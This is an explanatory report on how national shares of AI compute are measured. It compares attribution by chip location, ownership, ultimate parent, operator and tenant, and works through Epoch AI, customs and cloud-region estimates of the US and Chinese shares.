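# Measuring which countries control AI compute: location, operator, owner and ultimate parent

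## What a national share of AI compute measures

AI compute is the capacity of specialised chips to train and run AI models. Researchers and governments often divide it up by country, giving each a percentage of the world's total. To do this they need an attribution rule, which assigns each unit of compute to a country. Several such rules are in use, and they produce different national shares.

*Geopolitics of AI*, from Epoch AI, a research group that estimates how many AI chips exist and where they go, reports shares of AI compute by location and by owner. Since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. These shares are by location, so the US figure includes chips that a foreign firm or a small American cloud company keeps in Texas. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, the "hyperscalers") held 71% of the world's AI compute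 at the end of 2025. That figure is close to the 72% only by coincidence, because it is a share by owner and includes any chips the five companies keep in Ireland or Singapore.

### One site and its claimants

A hypothetical data center outside Dublin holds 10,000 Nvidia H100s, the chip many analysts use as a unit of compute. A property company owns the building and leases it to the Irish subsidiary of an American cloud company. The subsidiary bought the chips and rents all of them as a cloud service to a German firm, which trains its models there. This compute could be counted as Irish by location, American by ultimate parent or German by user.

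The site is invented, but mixtures like this are common. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) examined 775 data center projects outside the United States and found that 537 involved another country's government or companies. Assessing the Dublin site means working out what each party could actually do to the machines.

Ireland is the host country, meaning the chips are physically there. Its government can grant or refuse planning permission, have the grid connection cut, and send police into the building. It can therefore stop the chips from running, but controlling what they compute is much harder, because physical access to a server does not provide a login.

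The building owner has a similar physical power on a smaller scale. Data center landlords often run the electricity supply and cooling, and those that do can shut the chips down quickly, although they cannot sell them and their tenants would sue over a shutdown.

The chip owner can. It can also move them to another country, or pledge them to a bank. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a database that assigns the world's AI chips to companies, comes with a warning that ownership gets blurry here: outside investors hold part of some technology companies' data centers through joint ventures, and other clusters serve as collateral for loans. On paper the chip owner in Dublin is an Irish company. Most people would call the chips American anyway, because they look straight through the subsidiary to the ultimate parent, the company at the top of the chain of ownership or control. The parent can instruct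 the subsidiary, replace its directors, or sell the whole business with the chips inside it. (Finding the top of the chain can take several steps.)

The operator is the company that runs the data center or sells cloud service from it. It has the most direct control over the computing and can restrict or end a customer's access. It also has billing records and basic technical data on how customers use the hardware. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* that an operator could probably use these to tell a large training run from inference (running a finished model to answer requests) and to add up how much compute a customer consumed. Without access to the customer's code and data, it could not tell which data went into the model or whether the customer had run a particular safety evaluation.

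"Operator" can be ambiguous, though. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export-control office, observed in its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) that one company may own a data center, another guard it, another own the chips, another decide who may log in, and another use the compute. Richardson and colleagues counted a company as an operator if it either ran the data center or provided cloud services. By that definition, the Dublin site could have two operators, the landlord and the cloud company, which may come from different countries.

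The tenant is the customer that rents the compute and decides what runs on it. The German firm can use the machines but has almost no power to keep them if somebody upstream wants to cut off its access. Even some of the largest AI developers are normally in this position. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's compute at the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. OpenAI owned very little of it, and Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave supplied most of it. Compute can also be sublet. Microsoft, for example, rents some from smaller clouds and then rents it to its own customers. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) caution in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* that a system's location need not determine who uses it, because many systems are available remotely.

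The last party is the chip designer, Nvidia, which has sold the chips and has no say in the daily running of the site. Most of the leverage belongs to its home government, which can decide who receives the next shipment. Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025), in *AI Compute Sovereignty*, treat the chip vendor's nationality as a separate level of control, alongside territory and the nationality of the data center's owner. Counting by chip designer is a blunt way to divide compute among countries. Richardson and colleagues found American-designed chips in every AI project in their collection for which they had chip information, so this method would assign all of those projects to the United States.

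### Units of capacity

Before anyone can assign capacity to countries they have to measure it, and each of the usual units has something wrong with it.

The most common unit in research is the H100-equivalent (H100e). Epoch AI calculates it by dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 does about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses the unit for want of a better one, but notes that it leaves out memory bandwidth, memory capacity and software. These also affect how useful a chip is, so two countries with equal H100e could get quite different amounts of work from their chips.

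Total processing performance (TPP), the unit in US export rules, multiplies a chip's peak trillions of operations per second by the bit length of the numbers involved. An H100 does about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of roughly 15,800, and the Dublin site has about 158 million. US rules single out chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025). That threshold is a little under a third of an H100's TPP. TPP is also a peak figure and has the same limitations as H100e. For most recent chips, one unit converts directly into the other. They diverge for chips that do not support 8-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI uses the 16-bit rate for those chips, and if it still divides by the H100's 8-bit rate, their H100e is about half what their TPP would imply.

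Megawatts are a useful measure because companies disclose them and power lines are hard to hide, but a figure may cover only the chips or the whole data center. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so the chips in Dublin need up to 7 megawatts. By Epoch AI's rule of thumb, a whole data center draws roughly twice as much as its chips, so the same site needs about 14 megawatts. Computing capacity per megawatt also changes from year to year. OpenAI reported about 0.2 gigawatts of compute at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI converts to 103,000 and 1.7 million H100e, or roughly 500 and 900 H100e per megawatt. A country with older or less efficient chips therefore looks larger in megawatts than in operations.

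Richardson and colleagues could not find chip counts for most of their projects, so they fell back on reported investment, $360 billion in all, as a proxy for capacity. They acknowledge that this ignores bulk discounts and differences between countries in the cost of construction labor and imported equipment. Their total also includes projects that were only planned.

Still, investment value is a better measure than the number of sites. American companies operate 18% of the projects in that collection but 48% of the investment value. Counting cloud regions (clusters of large, interconnected data centers) has the same problem, because every region counts as one whatever its size. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, the Oxford census of nine public cloud providers found 132 regions with AI chips: 26 in the United States (about 20%), 22 in China (17%) and 27 in the European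 Union (20%). That puts the EU narrowly ahead of the United States, which has received 72% of the compute.

### The share formula

Whatever the unit, the arithmetic of a national share has the same form:

share(k) = Σᵢ Cᵢ · fᵢ(k) ÷ Σᵢ Cᵢ

Here Cᵢ is the capacity of site i, and fᵢ(k) is the fraction of that site that the analyst assigns to country k, somewhere between 0 and 1. Multiply each site's capacity by the country's fraction, add up, and divide by the capacity of all sites together. The attribution rule is the choice of f. For the Dublin site the choices look like this:

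| Attribution rule | Ireland | Germany | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the chips stand | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Legal chip owner (the subsidiary) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Chip owner's ultimate parent | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Tenant | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Chip designer | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The capacity stays at 10,000 H100e in every row. Analysts mostly use weights of 0 or 1, though the formula allows any value in between. If the German firm rented 6,000 of the chips and a French firm rented the rest, a count by tenant would assign 0.6 of the site to Germany and 0.4 to France. A joint venture could be split the same way. Epoch AI usually assigns a shared site to one technology company instead, and it describes its attribution as informal.

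National shares add up to 100% if the fractions assigned to countries for each site add up to 1, but the total is often different. Richardson and colleagues found no operator for 36% of the investment value in their collection, so that money counts toward the total but not toward any country's share. The shares can also add up to more than 100%, because several states may have legal grounds for giving orders about the same data center. An analyst measuring how much compute each state has some claim over will count a data center in Dublin once for Ireland and again for the United States.

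Their headline estimate, that the US government could claim jurisdiction over about 76% of global compute, is the formula with two terms:

0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) = 0.76

The 0.54 is the share of capacity located in the United States, where f is 1. For the remaining 0.46, which is abroad, Richardson and colleagues apply an average f of 0.48, the American operators' part of the investment value. The inputs measure different things. The 54%, from the market-research firm Synergy, covers hyperscale data centers in general, while the 48% is a share of dollars in a sample of announced projects. The sum is reliable only if dollars track capacity and the sample resembles the rest of the world. Richardson and colleagues call the resulting 76% an initial estimate and think it may be too high, because public data on Chinese investment is thin. National shares measured this way also overlap. Host governments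 keep their own claims over the 46% abroad, so adding theirs to the American 76% gives 122%.

### Who uses the figures

Export-control officials have written attribution rules into law and have changed which rule they use. Under BIS's January 2025 framework, many countries had an allocation of TPP, and a chip sent there under an ordinary license counted against the host country's allocation. A company with a special authorization got its own allocation, and its chips stopped counting against the country's, even though they were still located there. Companies with the broadest authorization had to keep at least 75% of their controlled chips in the United States and certain allied countries, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025).

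BIS never enforced the framework and rescinded it in November 2026. The replacement rule depends on who the customer is. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), suppliers need a license for advanced chips if they know that the data center will provide more than 12 million TPP to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or certain other countries. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* converts that to about 760 H100s. So if the German tenant in Dublin had a Chinese parent, renting under 8% of the site would be enough to exceed the threshold.

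Governments outside the United States use the figures to judge how much they depend on foreigners, an issue they usually call sovereignty. Location alone is rarely enough for this purpose. The Oxford researchers reserve the highest level of compute sovereignty for countries that have domestic data centers run by domestically owned cloud companies, and in their census only the United States, China and a handful of European countries qualify. The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act also combines the two criteria. According to Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying*, it has four tiers, each with its own standard of European ownership and localization. Dublin would do well on localization but badly on ownership.

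National shares are most often used to compare the United States and China. ChinaTalk argues that the comparison is worth attempting because without a credible number nobody can tell how well export controls are working. Such a number requires a rule for Chinese companies that rent chips abroad, as well as data on Chinese compute, which is scarce. Federal Reserve staff (2026), who chart Epoch AI's data, warn that the Chinese data points are lower bounds because they reflect only verified systems. Any compute missing from China's total is also missing from the world total, so the omission lowers China's share and raises every other country's.

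## Counting compute by where the chips are

The simplest rule attributes all of a data center's compute to the country it is in. This is hard to apply because nobody publishes a full register of AI chips and their locations. Analysts instead compile lists of large clusters, follow chips through customs records, or count the sites that cloud and data center companies run. These methods cover different parts of the world's compute, and their estimates of the US share range from 20% to 75%.

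### Lists of clusters

The 75% comes from *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, an April 2025 study by Pilz and colleagues. They built a list of AI supercomputers from automated Google searches, company announcements, earlier compilations and the Top500, a public ranking that supercomputer owners enter voluntarily. For each system they looked up the chips, owner, location and date it started operating. They then multiplied the number of chips by each chip's advertised peak rate and added up the results by country. The United States had about 75% of the total and China 15%. Britain, Germany and Japan, which used to be major supercomputing powers, had marginal shares.

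To get onto the list, a system had to be on a single campus, contain chips suited to training large models, and reach at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading AI supercomputer at the time it opened. In March 2025 the leader was Colossus, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI, which had 200,000 chips, so a new cluster needed roughly 2,000 similar chips to qualify. The hypothetical Dublin site, with 10,000, would have qualified. A country that opened fifty clusters of 1,000 chips each would have had five times as much compute as the Dublin site, but its share would have been zero because none of its clusters would have been listed.

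The list also misses most of the systems that do qualify. Pilz and colleagues compared their total with estimates of chip production and sales, and concluded that they had captured 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. They found a larger share, about half, of the systems used for the 25 largest known training runs.

How much this matters depends on where the missing systems are. If the list covers 15% of capacity, the US share of the whole is

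0.15 × 0.75 + 0.85 × m

where m is the US share of the capacity that is not on the list. In principle m could be anything from 0 to 1, which puts the United States somewhere between 11% and 96%. Nobody believes either extreme. But the 75% depends much more on Pilz and colleagues' judgment that their list is broadly representative than on the 470 systems they added up.

That judgment about the US share could be wrong in either direction. Google says little about where it puts its TPUs, the AI chips it designs for itself, so the list has few of them. Many are probably in the United States, and leaving them out would make the US share too low. But American companies may announce their clusters more readily than others do, which would make the share too high. The Chinese data are harder to check than the rest because the public version gives Chinese systems no names and only rounded figures.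 An outsider who reads about a new cluster in Guizhou cannot easily tell whether the list already includes it.

### Customs and production records

A customs count is meant to cover every AI chip, including those in unannounced clusters. The main example is the AI Chip Imports explorer, which Lucio Melito and Isabel Juniewicz of Epoch AI introduced in October 2026. It is the source of the 72% US share and the 10% Chinese share. Melito and Juniewicz use customs records from around the world and domestic production data to estimate where chips have ended up. They need the production data because a chip that Huawei makes and installs in China never crosses a border.

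Nearly all advanced AI chips go through Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins the processor and its memory into a finished part, according to the Taiwanese news article *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). Most chips that reach a foreign data center therefore appear first in Taiwan's export records. These records are a useful starting point for counting chips by location, but the chips are harder to trace after they leave Taiwan.

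Trade data can miss AI chips because they rarely travel on their own. Customs officers sort goods by numeric code, and the United States has a code for GPUs, the type of chip that Nvidia sells. Imports under that code are far smaller than one would expect from the number of Nvidia chips that TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, produces. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) think a plausible reason is that GPUs enter the country inside servers and graphics cards, which have their own codes. Chips in general have the same problem. The think tank AEI's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025) calculates that the United States must import, on net, about 15% of the chips the world makes, while its official chip imports are $40 billion, or 3% of the world total.

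Adding the codes for servers and other computers solves this, but it also counts machines unrelated to AI, such as laptops, which Federal Reserve staff cite as a category that would inflate the total. Countries can also file the same product under different codes, so comparing several related codes together is safer. Across three codes for computers and computer parts, the United States and Taiwan reported roughly $13 billion of trade in July 2025.

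Another difficulty is that some servers pass through one country on their way to another. Mexico supplied 34.5% of US server imports in the first half of 2026, just behind Taiwan's 36%, according to Mexico News Daily's *Mexico moves past Taiwan as the top AI server exporter*. S&P Global (2026) puts Mexico's own server purchases from Taiwan at $28.4 billion and says they led a 146% rise in Mexico's imports from Taiwan over the year to June 2026.

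Suppose 1,000 chips go from Taiwan to a factory in Mexico and then on to Texas. Mexico records 1,000 chips coming in, and so does the United States. Adding up imports gives a world total of 2,000 chips and a US share of 50%, although there are only 1,000 chips and all of them are in Texas. The usual remedy is to work out a balance for each country k:

net(k) = production in k + imports into k − exports from k

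Exports have to include re-exports, which are goods a country imported and then sent out again. Mexico's balance is then 1,000 − 1,000 = 0, and the United States gets all 1,000.

The balance of imports and exports is reliable only if the export records are. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, takes the gap as a sign of smuggling. The gap also makes it hard to divide compute between the two countries, because $3.2 billion of servers would be counted in Malaysia using its export records and in China using Chinese import records. If smugglers get chips past both customs offices, the balance wrongly counts those chips in Malaysia, and the error can't be detected from the records.

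Hong Kong causes a similar but smaller problem. AEI points out that UN trade data treat it as separate from mainland China, so a chip shipped between them counts as an export and inflates the world total.

Finally, customs officers record goods and their value, which analysts have to convert into compute. The result depends heavily on the type of chip. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that summarizes the explorer, reports that China received 18% of the world's AI chips by number but less than 10% of the computing power. These figures imply that the average chip in China has about half the performance of the average chip elsewhere.

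The 72% is also a cumulative share since 2022, and the yearly shares have changed a lot. According to Banyan Hill, the United States received 60 to 63% of new compute in each year from 2022 to 2024, about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. For these to average 72%, the first half of 2026 must have added more compute than 2022 to 2024 combined, so the total mostly reflects the last year and a half.

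The explorer and the list of clusters give similar US shares, 72% and 75%, but for different dates, so the two figures don't confirm each other. The list ends in March 2025, and deliveries up to the end of 2024 give the United States a little over 60%. For roughly the same date, the list therefore puts the US share about a dozen percentage points higher than the deliveries do.

Both could be right, because they count different things. The list includes only large systems, and it seems likely that the largest clusters are more concentrated in the United States than AI chips in general. This fits the totals for countries other than the United States and China, which have about 10% of the compute on the list and about 18% in the explorer, where smaller installations count too. Alternatively, the list may overstate the US share because American clusters are easier to find. I lean towards the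 explorer for questions about all AI compute, but the list is still useful for asking where the biggest training runs could take place.

### Cloud regions and megawatts

Companies that rent out compute have to tell customers where it is, so researchers can also count compute by the locations these companies list. In *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wu and Hawkins (2024) used the cloud regions of the largest providers to record which countries had AI chips for rent and of what kind. They sorted countries into a "Compute North", with chips suited to training models, a "Compute South", with chips more useful for running finished models, and "Compute Deserts", where the public cloud has no AI chips. They counted by territory because they expected that a state could more easily regulate AI systems when the compute is inside its borders.

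This kind of census is easy for others to repeat, and it includes small countries that never appear on a list of giant clusters. But it ignores the size of each region and leaves out chips that companies keep for their own use, which excludes some of the largest American sites. These omissions explain how the same researchers' 2025 census could find that only about 20% of AI cloud regions were in the United States.

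Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Data Center Count Hits 1,136* measures data center capacity in megawatts of critical IT load, which is the power available to the computing equipment, excluding cooling. By this measure, the United States had 54% of the world's hyperscale capacity at the end of 2024, and Europe and China each had roughly 15%.

The 54% is not a share of AI chips, though it is often cited in discussions of AI. A megawatt used to store photos counts as much as one used to train a model. The figure also excludes data centers that no hyperscale operator uses. *Hyperscalers Make Up Nearly Half of Global Data Center Capacity* (Oladimeji, 2026) reports, from later Synergy research, that hyperscale operators have 48% of the world's data center capacity, so the 54% describes only about half of that capacity.

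One plausible reason why the US share of AI chips is so much higher is that ordinary cloud services work better close to their users, who live all over the world, while a training run can take place almost anywhere with enough power. Whatever the reason, the difference affects other estimates. Richardson and colleagues used the 54% when they calculated that the US government could claim jurisdiction over 76% of global compute. With Epoch AI's 72% in its place, the same formula gives

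0.72 + (0.28 × 0.48) = 0.85

They worried that their estimate was too high. On this input, at least, it was probably too low.

### What location is good for

Location is the right rule for questions about electricity, because a data center takes power from the local grid whoever owns the chips. Colossus needed about 300 megawatts in March 2025, as much as 250,000 households, and the local utility would have had to supply the same amount to a foreign owner. Synergy Research Group's *Synergy Reports that U.S. Data Center Capacity Will Continue to Balloon* (2026) counts about 45 gigawatts of planned IT capacity in the United States, from 74 companies.

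National shares are too coarse to show where compute is concentrated. Twenty states and metropolitan areas have 60% of the world's hyperscale capacity, according to Synergy Research Group's *US Rises Again as Synergy Updates Its Ranking* (2026). Northern Virginia and the Beijing area together have 17%. Dublin is the only European market in the top twenty, so a total for Europe would hide how much of the capacity is in that one city.

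Location also matters in some laws, such as US export controls, which have long depended on the country a chip is going to. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* explains that until November 2026 a company in Singapore could buy advanced chips for its data center without a license. The new US rule requires a license for Singapore and four other countries. But it exempts buyers headquartered in the United States if the exporter reports the shipments every month, according to ChinaTalk, so even this rule is not purely territorial.

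Physical security also depends on location. The host government is usually the one that can send help after a fire, theft or missile strike, or seize the machines. Customs counts may be out of date for this purpose, because chips can move after they arrive. US policymakers have become interested in location verification, a group of methods for working out where a chip is. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* discusses these methods as a way to catch smuggling. They could also make location counts more accurate if governments or companies released the results.

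Counting chips by location doesn't show who is using them. The fund manager Stephen Wu writes in The Korea Times' *How China gets the Nvidia chips it needs to develop AI* (2026) that Nvidia chips can sit in Johor, Malaysia, "in full compliance while a customer in Shenzhen logs in". A count by location assigns all of that compute to Malaysia. ChinaTalk estimates that rented compute makes up roughly a fifth of China's supply, and China's share by location excludes whatever it rents abroad.

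Because a location count doesn't show who uses the chips, it also makes some host countries look like AI powers. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, says in ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* that four Southeast Asian countries rank among the top eight AI chip importers relative to the size of their economies: Singapore (third), Malaysia (fourth), Thailand (fifth) and Indonesia (eighth). He believes that demand that used to go to China moved to these countries. A location count cannot confirm or refute this, because it would give the same result if every customer were local.

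### From "hosts" to "owns"

Pilz and colleagues write that the United States "hosts" 75% of AI supercomputer performance. Some sources repeat this location figure as a claim about control or possession. *The AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the bank MUFG, cites Epoch AI and the Federal Reserve for the statement that the United States "controls" about 75% of the world's frontier AI compute, and the Taiwanese article by 何 says the United States holds 75%. CRN's *Hyperscale Data Centers Hit 1,300*, a trade magazine article on Synergy's data, makes a similar mistake in explaining the US share by location, 55%. It attributes this share to Amazon, Microsoft and Google being American companies, although their data centers in Dublin or Singapore do not count towards it.

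The slip is easy to make. Pilz and colleagues themselves refer in a caption to countries that "held" a share, and they explain the American lead by the dominance of American companies. That explanation is reasonable, but it doesn't turn one measure into the other. To get from the share a country hosts to the share its companies own, one has to subtract the foreign-owned chips on its soil and add the chips its companies own abroad:

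owned = hosted − foreign-owned at home + owned abroad

The United States could own a large amount of compute abroad. If the 48% American share that Richardson and colleagues found among projects abroad also held for ownership of the 25% of the world's compute that the United States does not host, it would add 12 percentage points to the American total. The claim that the United States "owns 75%" would then be correct only if foreigners owned compute inside the United States equal to about 12% of the world total. If they owned less, the claim would understate American ownership.

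For a country that mainly hosts other people's machines, the error is in the opposite direction and can be much bigger. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, found a similar mismatch between companies' nationality and where they operate across the wider AI supply chain, which they divide into 137 elements. Swiss companies have nine positions in it, only one of which involves production or operations in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies have one position, while Vietnam hosts four. Liu and Turobov add that neither a company's nationality nor where it operates is enough to establish government control.

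"Controls" is therefore a stronger claim than "hosts" or "owns". Even in the United States, hosting a data center does not by itself determine who uses it. The November 2026 rule on renting compute to Chinese companies applies to data centers abroad, so as it stands a Chinese company could still rent chips in Virginia that count toward the 75%, although ChinaTalk expects the government to clarify the rule.

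## Counting compute by which company owns the chips

Measuring the compute that American companies own, rather than the compute located in the United States, requires working out who bought the chips, which buyers rarely disclose. The main public estimate is the AI Chip Owners explorer, the database behind the hyperscalers' 71% share. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives its first results. Epoch AI starts from chip sales, divides them among buyers, converts the chips into H100e, and runs simulations to estimate how far off the results could be.

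### Estimating how many chips each designer sold

Nvidia and AMD report revenue but seldom chip numbers, so *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) divides revenue by an estimated price. AMD reported more than $5 billion in AI chip revenue for 2024. If all of it had come from MI300Xs, its main model that year, at $10,000 to $15,000 each, AMD would have sold about 330,000 to 500,000 chips. The actual calculation splits each quarter's revenue among several models.

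Google buys its TPUs from Broadcom, a chip company that helps design them. To count them, You et al. estimate how much of Broadcom's AI revenue came from Google and divide that by an estimate of what Google pays per chip. Amazon's chips are harder to trace. Amazon and its customer Anthropic have two large campuses, in Indiana and Mississippi, with about 1.3 million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips between them. You et al. judge that this is about half of all Trainium2s and estimate the total at 2.5 million.

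The Huawei figures are based on other analysts' reports, which disagree. You et al. put 2025 output at about 800,000 chips. The US Commerce Department said 200,000, though it may have meant only chips that China made without foreign parts.

### Dividing the sales among buyers

Nvidia chips provide most of the world's AI compute, so a count by owner depends mostly on how Nvidia's sales are divided among buyers. Nvidia tells investors what share of its data center revenue comes from its largest cloud customers, usually about half, but not how much each one spent. Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates for the missing figures and checks some of them against the buyers' capital spending.

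For example, analysts estimated that Meta accounted for about 9.5% of Nvidia's total revenue in 2024. Epoch AI assumes that Meta bought only data center products, which brought in about 88% of that revenue, so it puts Meta's share of data center revenue at 9.5 ÷ 0.88, or about 11%. Keeping the share at 11% for 2025 would mean that a shrinking part of Meta's capital spending went to Nvidia while AI was driving that spending up. Epoch AI found this implausible and raised the share to about 13%.

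The next step turns dollars into chips. Hyperscalers probably pay 5 to 10% less than smaller buyers, so their money goes further. If they make up a share h of the market and get a discount d, each of their dollars buys

(1 − h·d) ÷ (1 − d)

times as many chips as the average dollar. With h at 0.5 and a 10% discount, that is 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06, and Meta's 13% of the money becomes nearly 14% of the chips.

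A public statement by Meta allows a rough check of the model. In January 2024, Meta said it planned to buy 340,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, by the end of the year. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 2.7 million Hoppers in 2024, so Meta's planned purchase would be 12.5% of the total, a little above the 11% in the model. Meta never confirmed that it carried out the plan.

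Epoch AI uses different methods for other owners. It assigns all TPUs to Google, all Trainium chips to Amazon and all Huawei chips to Chinese customers. For xAI, it adds up the capacity of the company's data centers near Memphis, about 550,000 H100e at the end of 2025. For CoreWeave, it estimates the number of chips from power capacity. CoreWeave disclosed 250,000 chips and 360 megawatts at the end of 2024, and 850 megawatts a year later. After adjusting for the higher power draw of newer chips and for chips not yet in a data center, Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave has about 852,000 H100e.

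Epoch AI counts most chips when the designer records the revenue, which can be months before anyone switches them on, but it counts most of xAI's chips when the data center starts running. xAI's figure therefore lags behind the others.

### Simulating the uncertainty

Almost every input is a range. Meta's share of AMD's 2025 sales, for example, is 50% in the model, with an interval from 30% to 60%. Epoch AI therefore runs a Monte Carlo simulation, which picks a random value for each uncertain input, calculates how much compute each company owns, and repeats this many times (10,000 for CoreWeave). The published figure is the median result, and the confidence interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

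The median estimate for Google's TPUs is almost 4 million H100e, with an interval of 3.1 to 4.5 million. Including its Nvidia chips, Google has about 5 million H100e, roughly a quarter of the world total of about 20 million. If only the TPU estimate varied across that interval, Google's share would range from about 22% to 27%. The five hyperscalers' combined share would stay between about 70% and 72%, since they already own most of the total.

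Mistakes in dividing Nvidia's sales among companies matter less for national shares than for company shares. Epoch AI isn't sure how much Amazon and Google each bought in 2025 and assigns each about 9% of Nvidia's data center revenue. If Amazon's true share was 12% and Google's 6%, the ranking of companies would change but the American total would stay the same. That total depends mainly on the hyperscalers' combined share of Nvidia's revenue, the only one of these figures that Nvidia discloses.

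### Results and later changes

The hyperscalers' share rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Google was the largest owner because of its TPUs, while the other four rely mostly on Nvidia. Chinese companies together had just over 5%. Their share had fallen even though their compute grew almost fivefold, from 244,000 H100e at the start of 2024 to 1.16 million at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI figures that Chip Briefing's *Weekly* quotes from The New York Times.

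Epoch AI's newsletter put the hyperscalers' share lower, at about two-thirds, up from 60%. The difference is probably due to an error that Epoch AI (2026) corrected on April 15. It had counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice, once under Oracle and once among unnamed owners, which added about 1 million H100e to the world total. Adding 1 million to a total of 20 million lowers a 71% share to 68%.

Epoch AI also leaves out the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, and Huawei is the only Chinese chip designer in the ownership data. The first gap makes the American share too low and the second makes the Chinese share too low, but both gaps are probably small.

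In late November 2026, the 71% was still the newest ownership share on Epoch AI's list of publications. Epoch AI's Li finds in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's stock of 8-bit compute grew 2.6 times in a year. If growth has kept that pace since the end of 2025, the chips used to calculate the 71% now make up less than half of the total.

The hyperscalers' share may have fallen since then. Nvidia said its other customers led sales growth in the quarter ending January 2026. Anthropic has ordered $21 billion of TPUs, and Epoch AI estimates it could own 10 to 20% of the TPUs produced in 2026. Those chips would count as Anthropic's instead of Google's, which would lower the hyperscalers' share without lowering the American share.

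The ranking also depends on the unit used to measure compute. Li's growth figure of 4.6 times comes from an index of how many requests a chip can serve when it runs AI agents, which depends on memory as well as arithmetic. The Russian news article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) reports that by mid-2026 Nvidia's Blackwell chips had 50% of the world's peak compute but 73% of its capacity on this index. Counting by inference capacity would therefore raise the share of companies with many Blackwells and presumably lower China's, since Huawei has become the country's main source of computing power.

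### From companies to countries

To get national shares from this data, an analyst assigns each company to the country of its headquarters and adds up the compute for each country. Compute that a lab rents is counted under the cloud company that owns it, so OpenAI's and Anthropic's rented chips appear under Microsoft, Amazon and other cloud companies. "China" covers chips that companies in mainland China bought through official channels. It doesn't mean that the Chinese state owns them, and it leaves out smuggled chips and compute that Chinese firms rent abroad.

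Every owner that Epoch AI names individually is American. The table below gives its estimates for the end of 2025 and each owner's share of the world total of 20 million H100e. Tesla's figure comes from the company itself and dates from September.

| Owner | H100e | Share of world |
|---|---|---|
| Five hyperscalers | 14.2 million | 71% |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 million | 4.3% |
| xAI | 0.55 million | 2.8% |
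| Tesla | 0.12 million | 0.6% |
| Chinese companies | 1.16 million | 5.8% |
| Everyone else | 3.1 million | 15.5% |

If none of the chips in the last row belong to American companies, the US share is 71 + 4.3 + 2.8 + 0.6, or about 79%. If all of them do, the US share is everything except China's part, or about 94%.

The upper bound is too high. Neoclouds, the newer companies that mostly rent out AI chips, probably own much of the last row. Some, such as Lambda, are American, but Nscale is British and Nebius has its headquarters in Amsterdam. The row also includes most of what Nvidia calls "sovereign AI", projects that governments outside the United States support to build their own countries' capacity. These projects brought in 15% of Nvidia's data center revenue in 2025, mainly from customers in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and Britain. Companies own most of the projects, and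 many of those companies are neoclouds from outside the United States.

Epoch AI's figures for Oracle give a rough size for sovereign AI. Epoch AI estimates that Oracle bought 7 to 8% of Nvidia's AI chips in 2025, which came to just over 500,000 H100e in the first three quarters. This implies that Nvidia sold about 6.7 million H100e in that time. Fifteen percent of that is 1 million, or 5% of the world total, before counting the fourth quarter. Subtracting smuggled chips, which are also in the last row, would remove about 3 points more at Epoch AI's median estimate. That leaves the US share between 79% and about 86%. It could be higher than 86%, because American companies may own some sovereign projects and because some chips that Nvidia sold as sovereign AI may later have been smuggled, in which case the subtraction counts them twice.

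The unnamed owners change the United States' share by several percentage points, but they make up nearly the whole count for other countries except China. Britain's share could be almost nothing or more than 10%, and readers can't tell which from the explorer.

### Why owners do not reveal locations

The explorer doesn't record where the companies keep their chips, but comparing its count with customs data gives some indication. By the end of 2025 the United States had received less than 72% of the world's AI compute, while American companies owned at least 79%. If both estimates are right, American companies own more compute abroad than foreign companies own in the United States, by at least 7% of the world total. These figures don't show which countries the American-owned compute abroad is in.

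Matching owners to individual sites would answer this, but the public lists of sites are too incomplete. Epoch AI's list of the largest data centers had more than 60 sites in July 2026 and covered about 27% of the world's deployed AI compute (Liang 2026, *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*).

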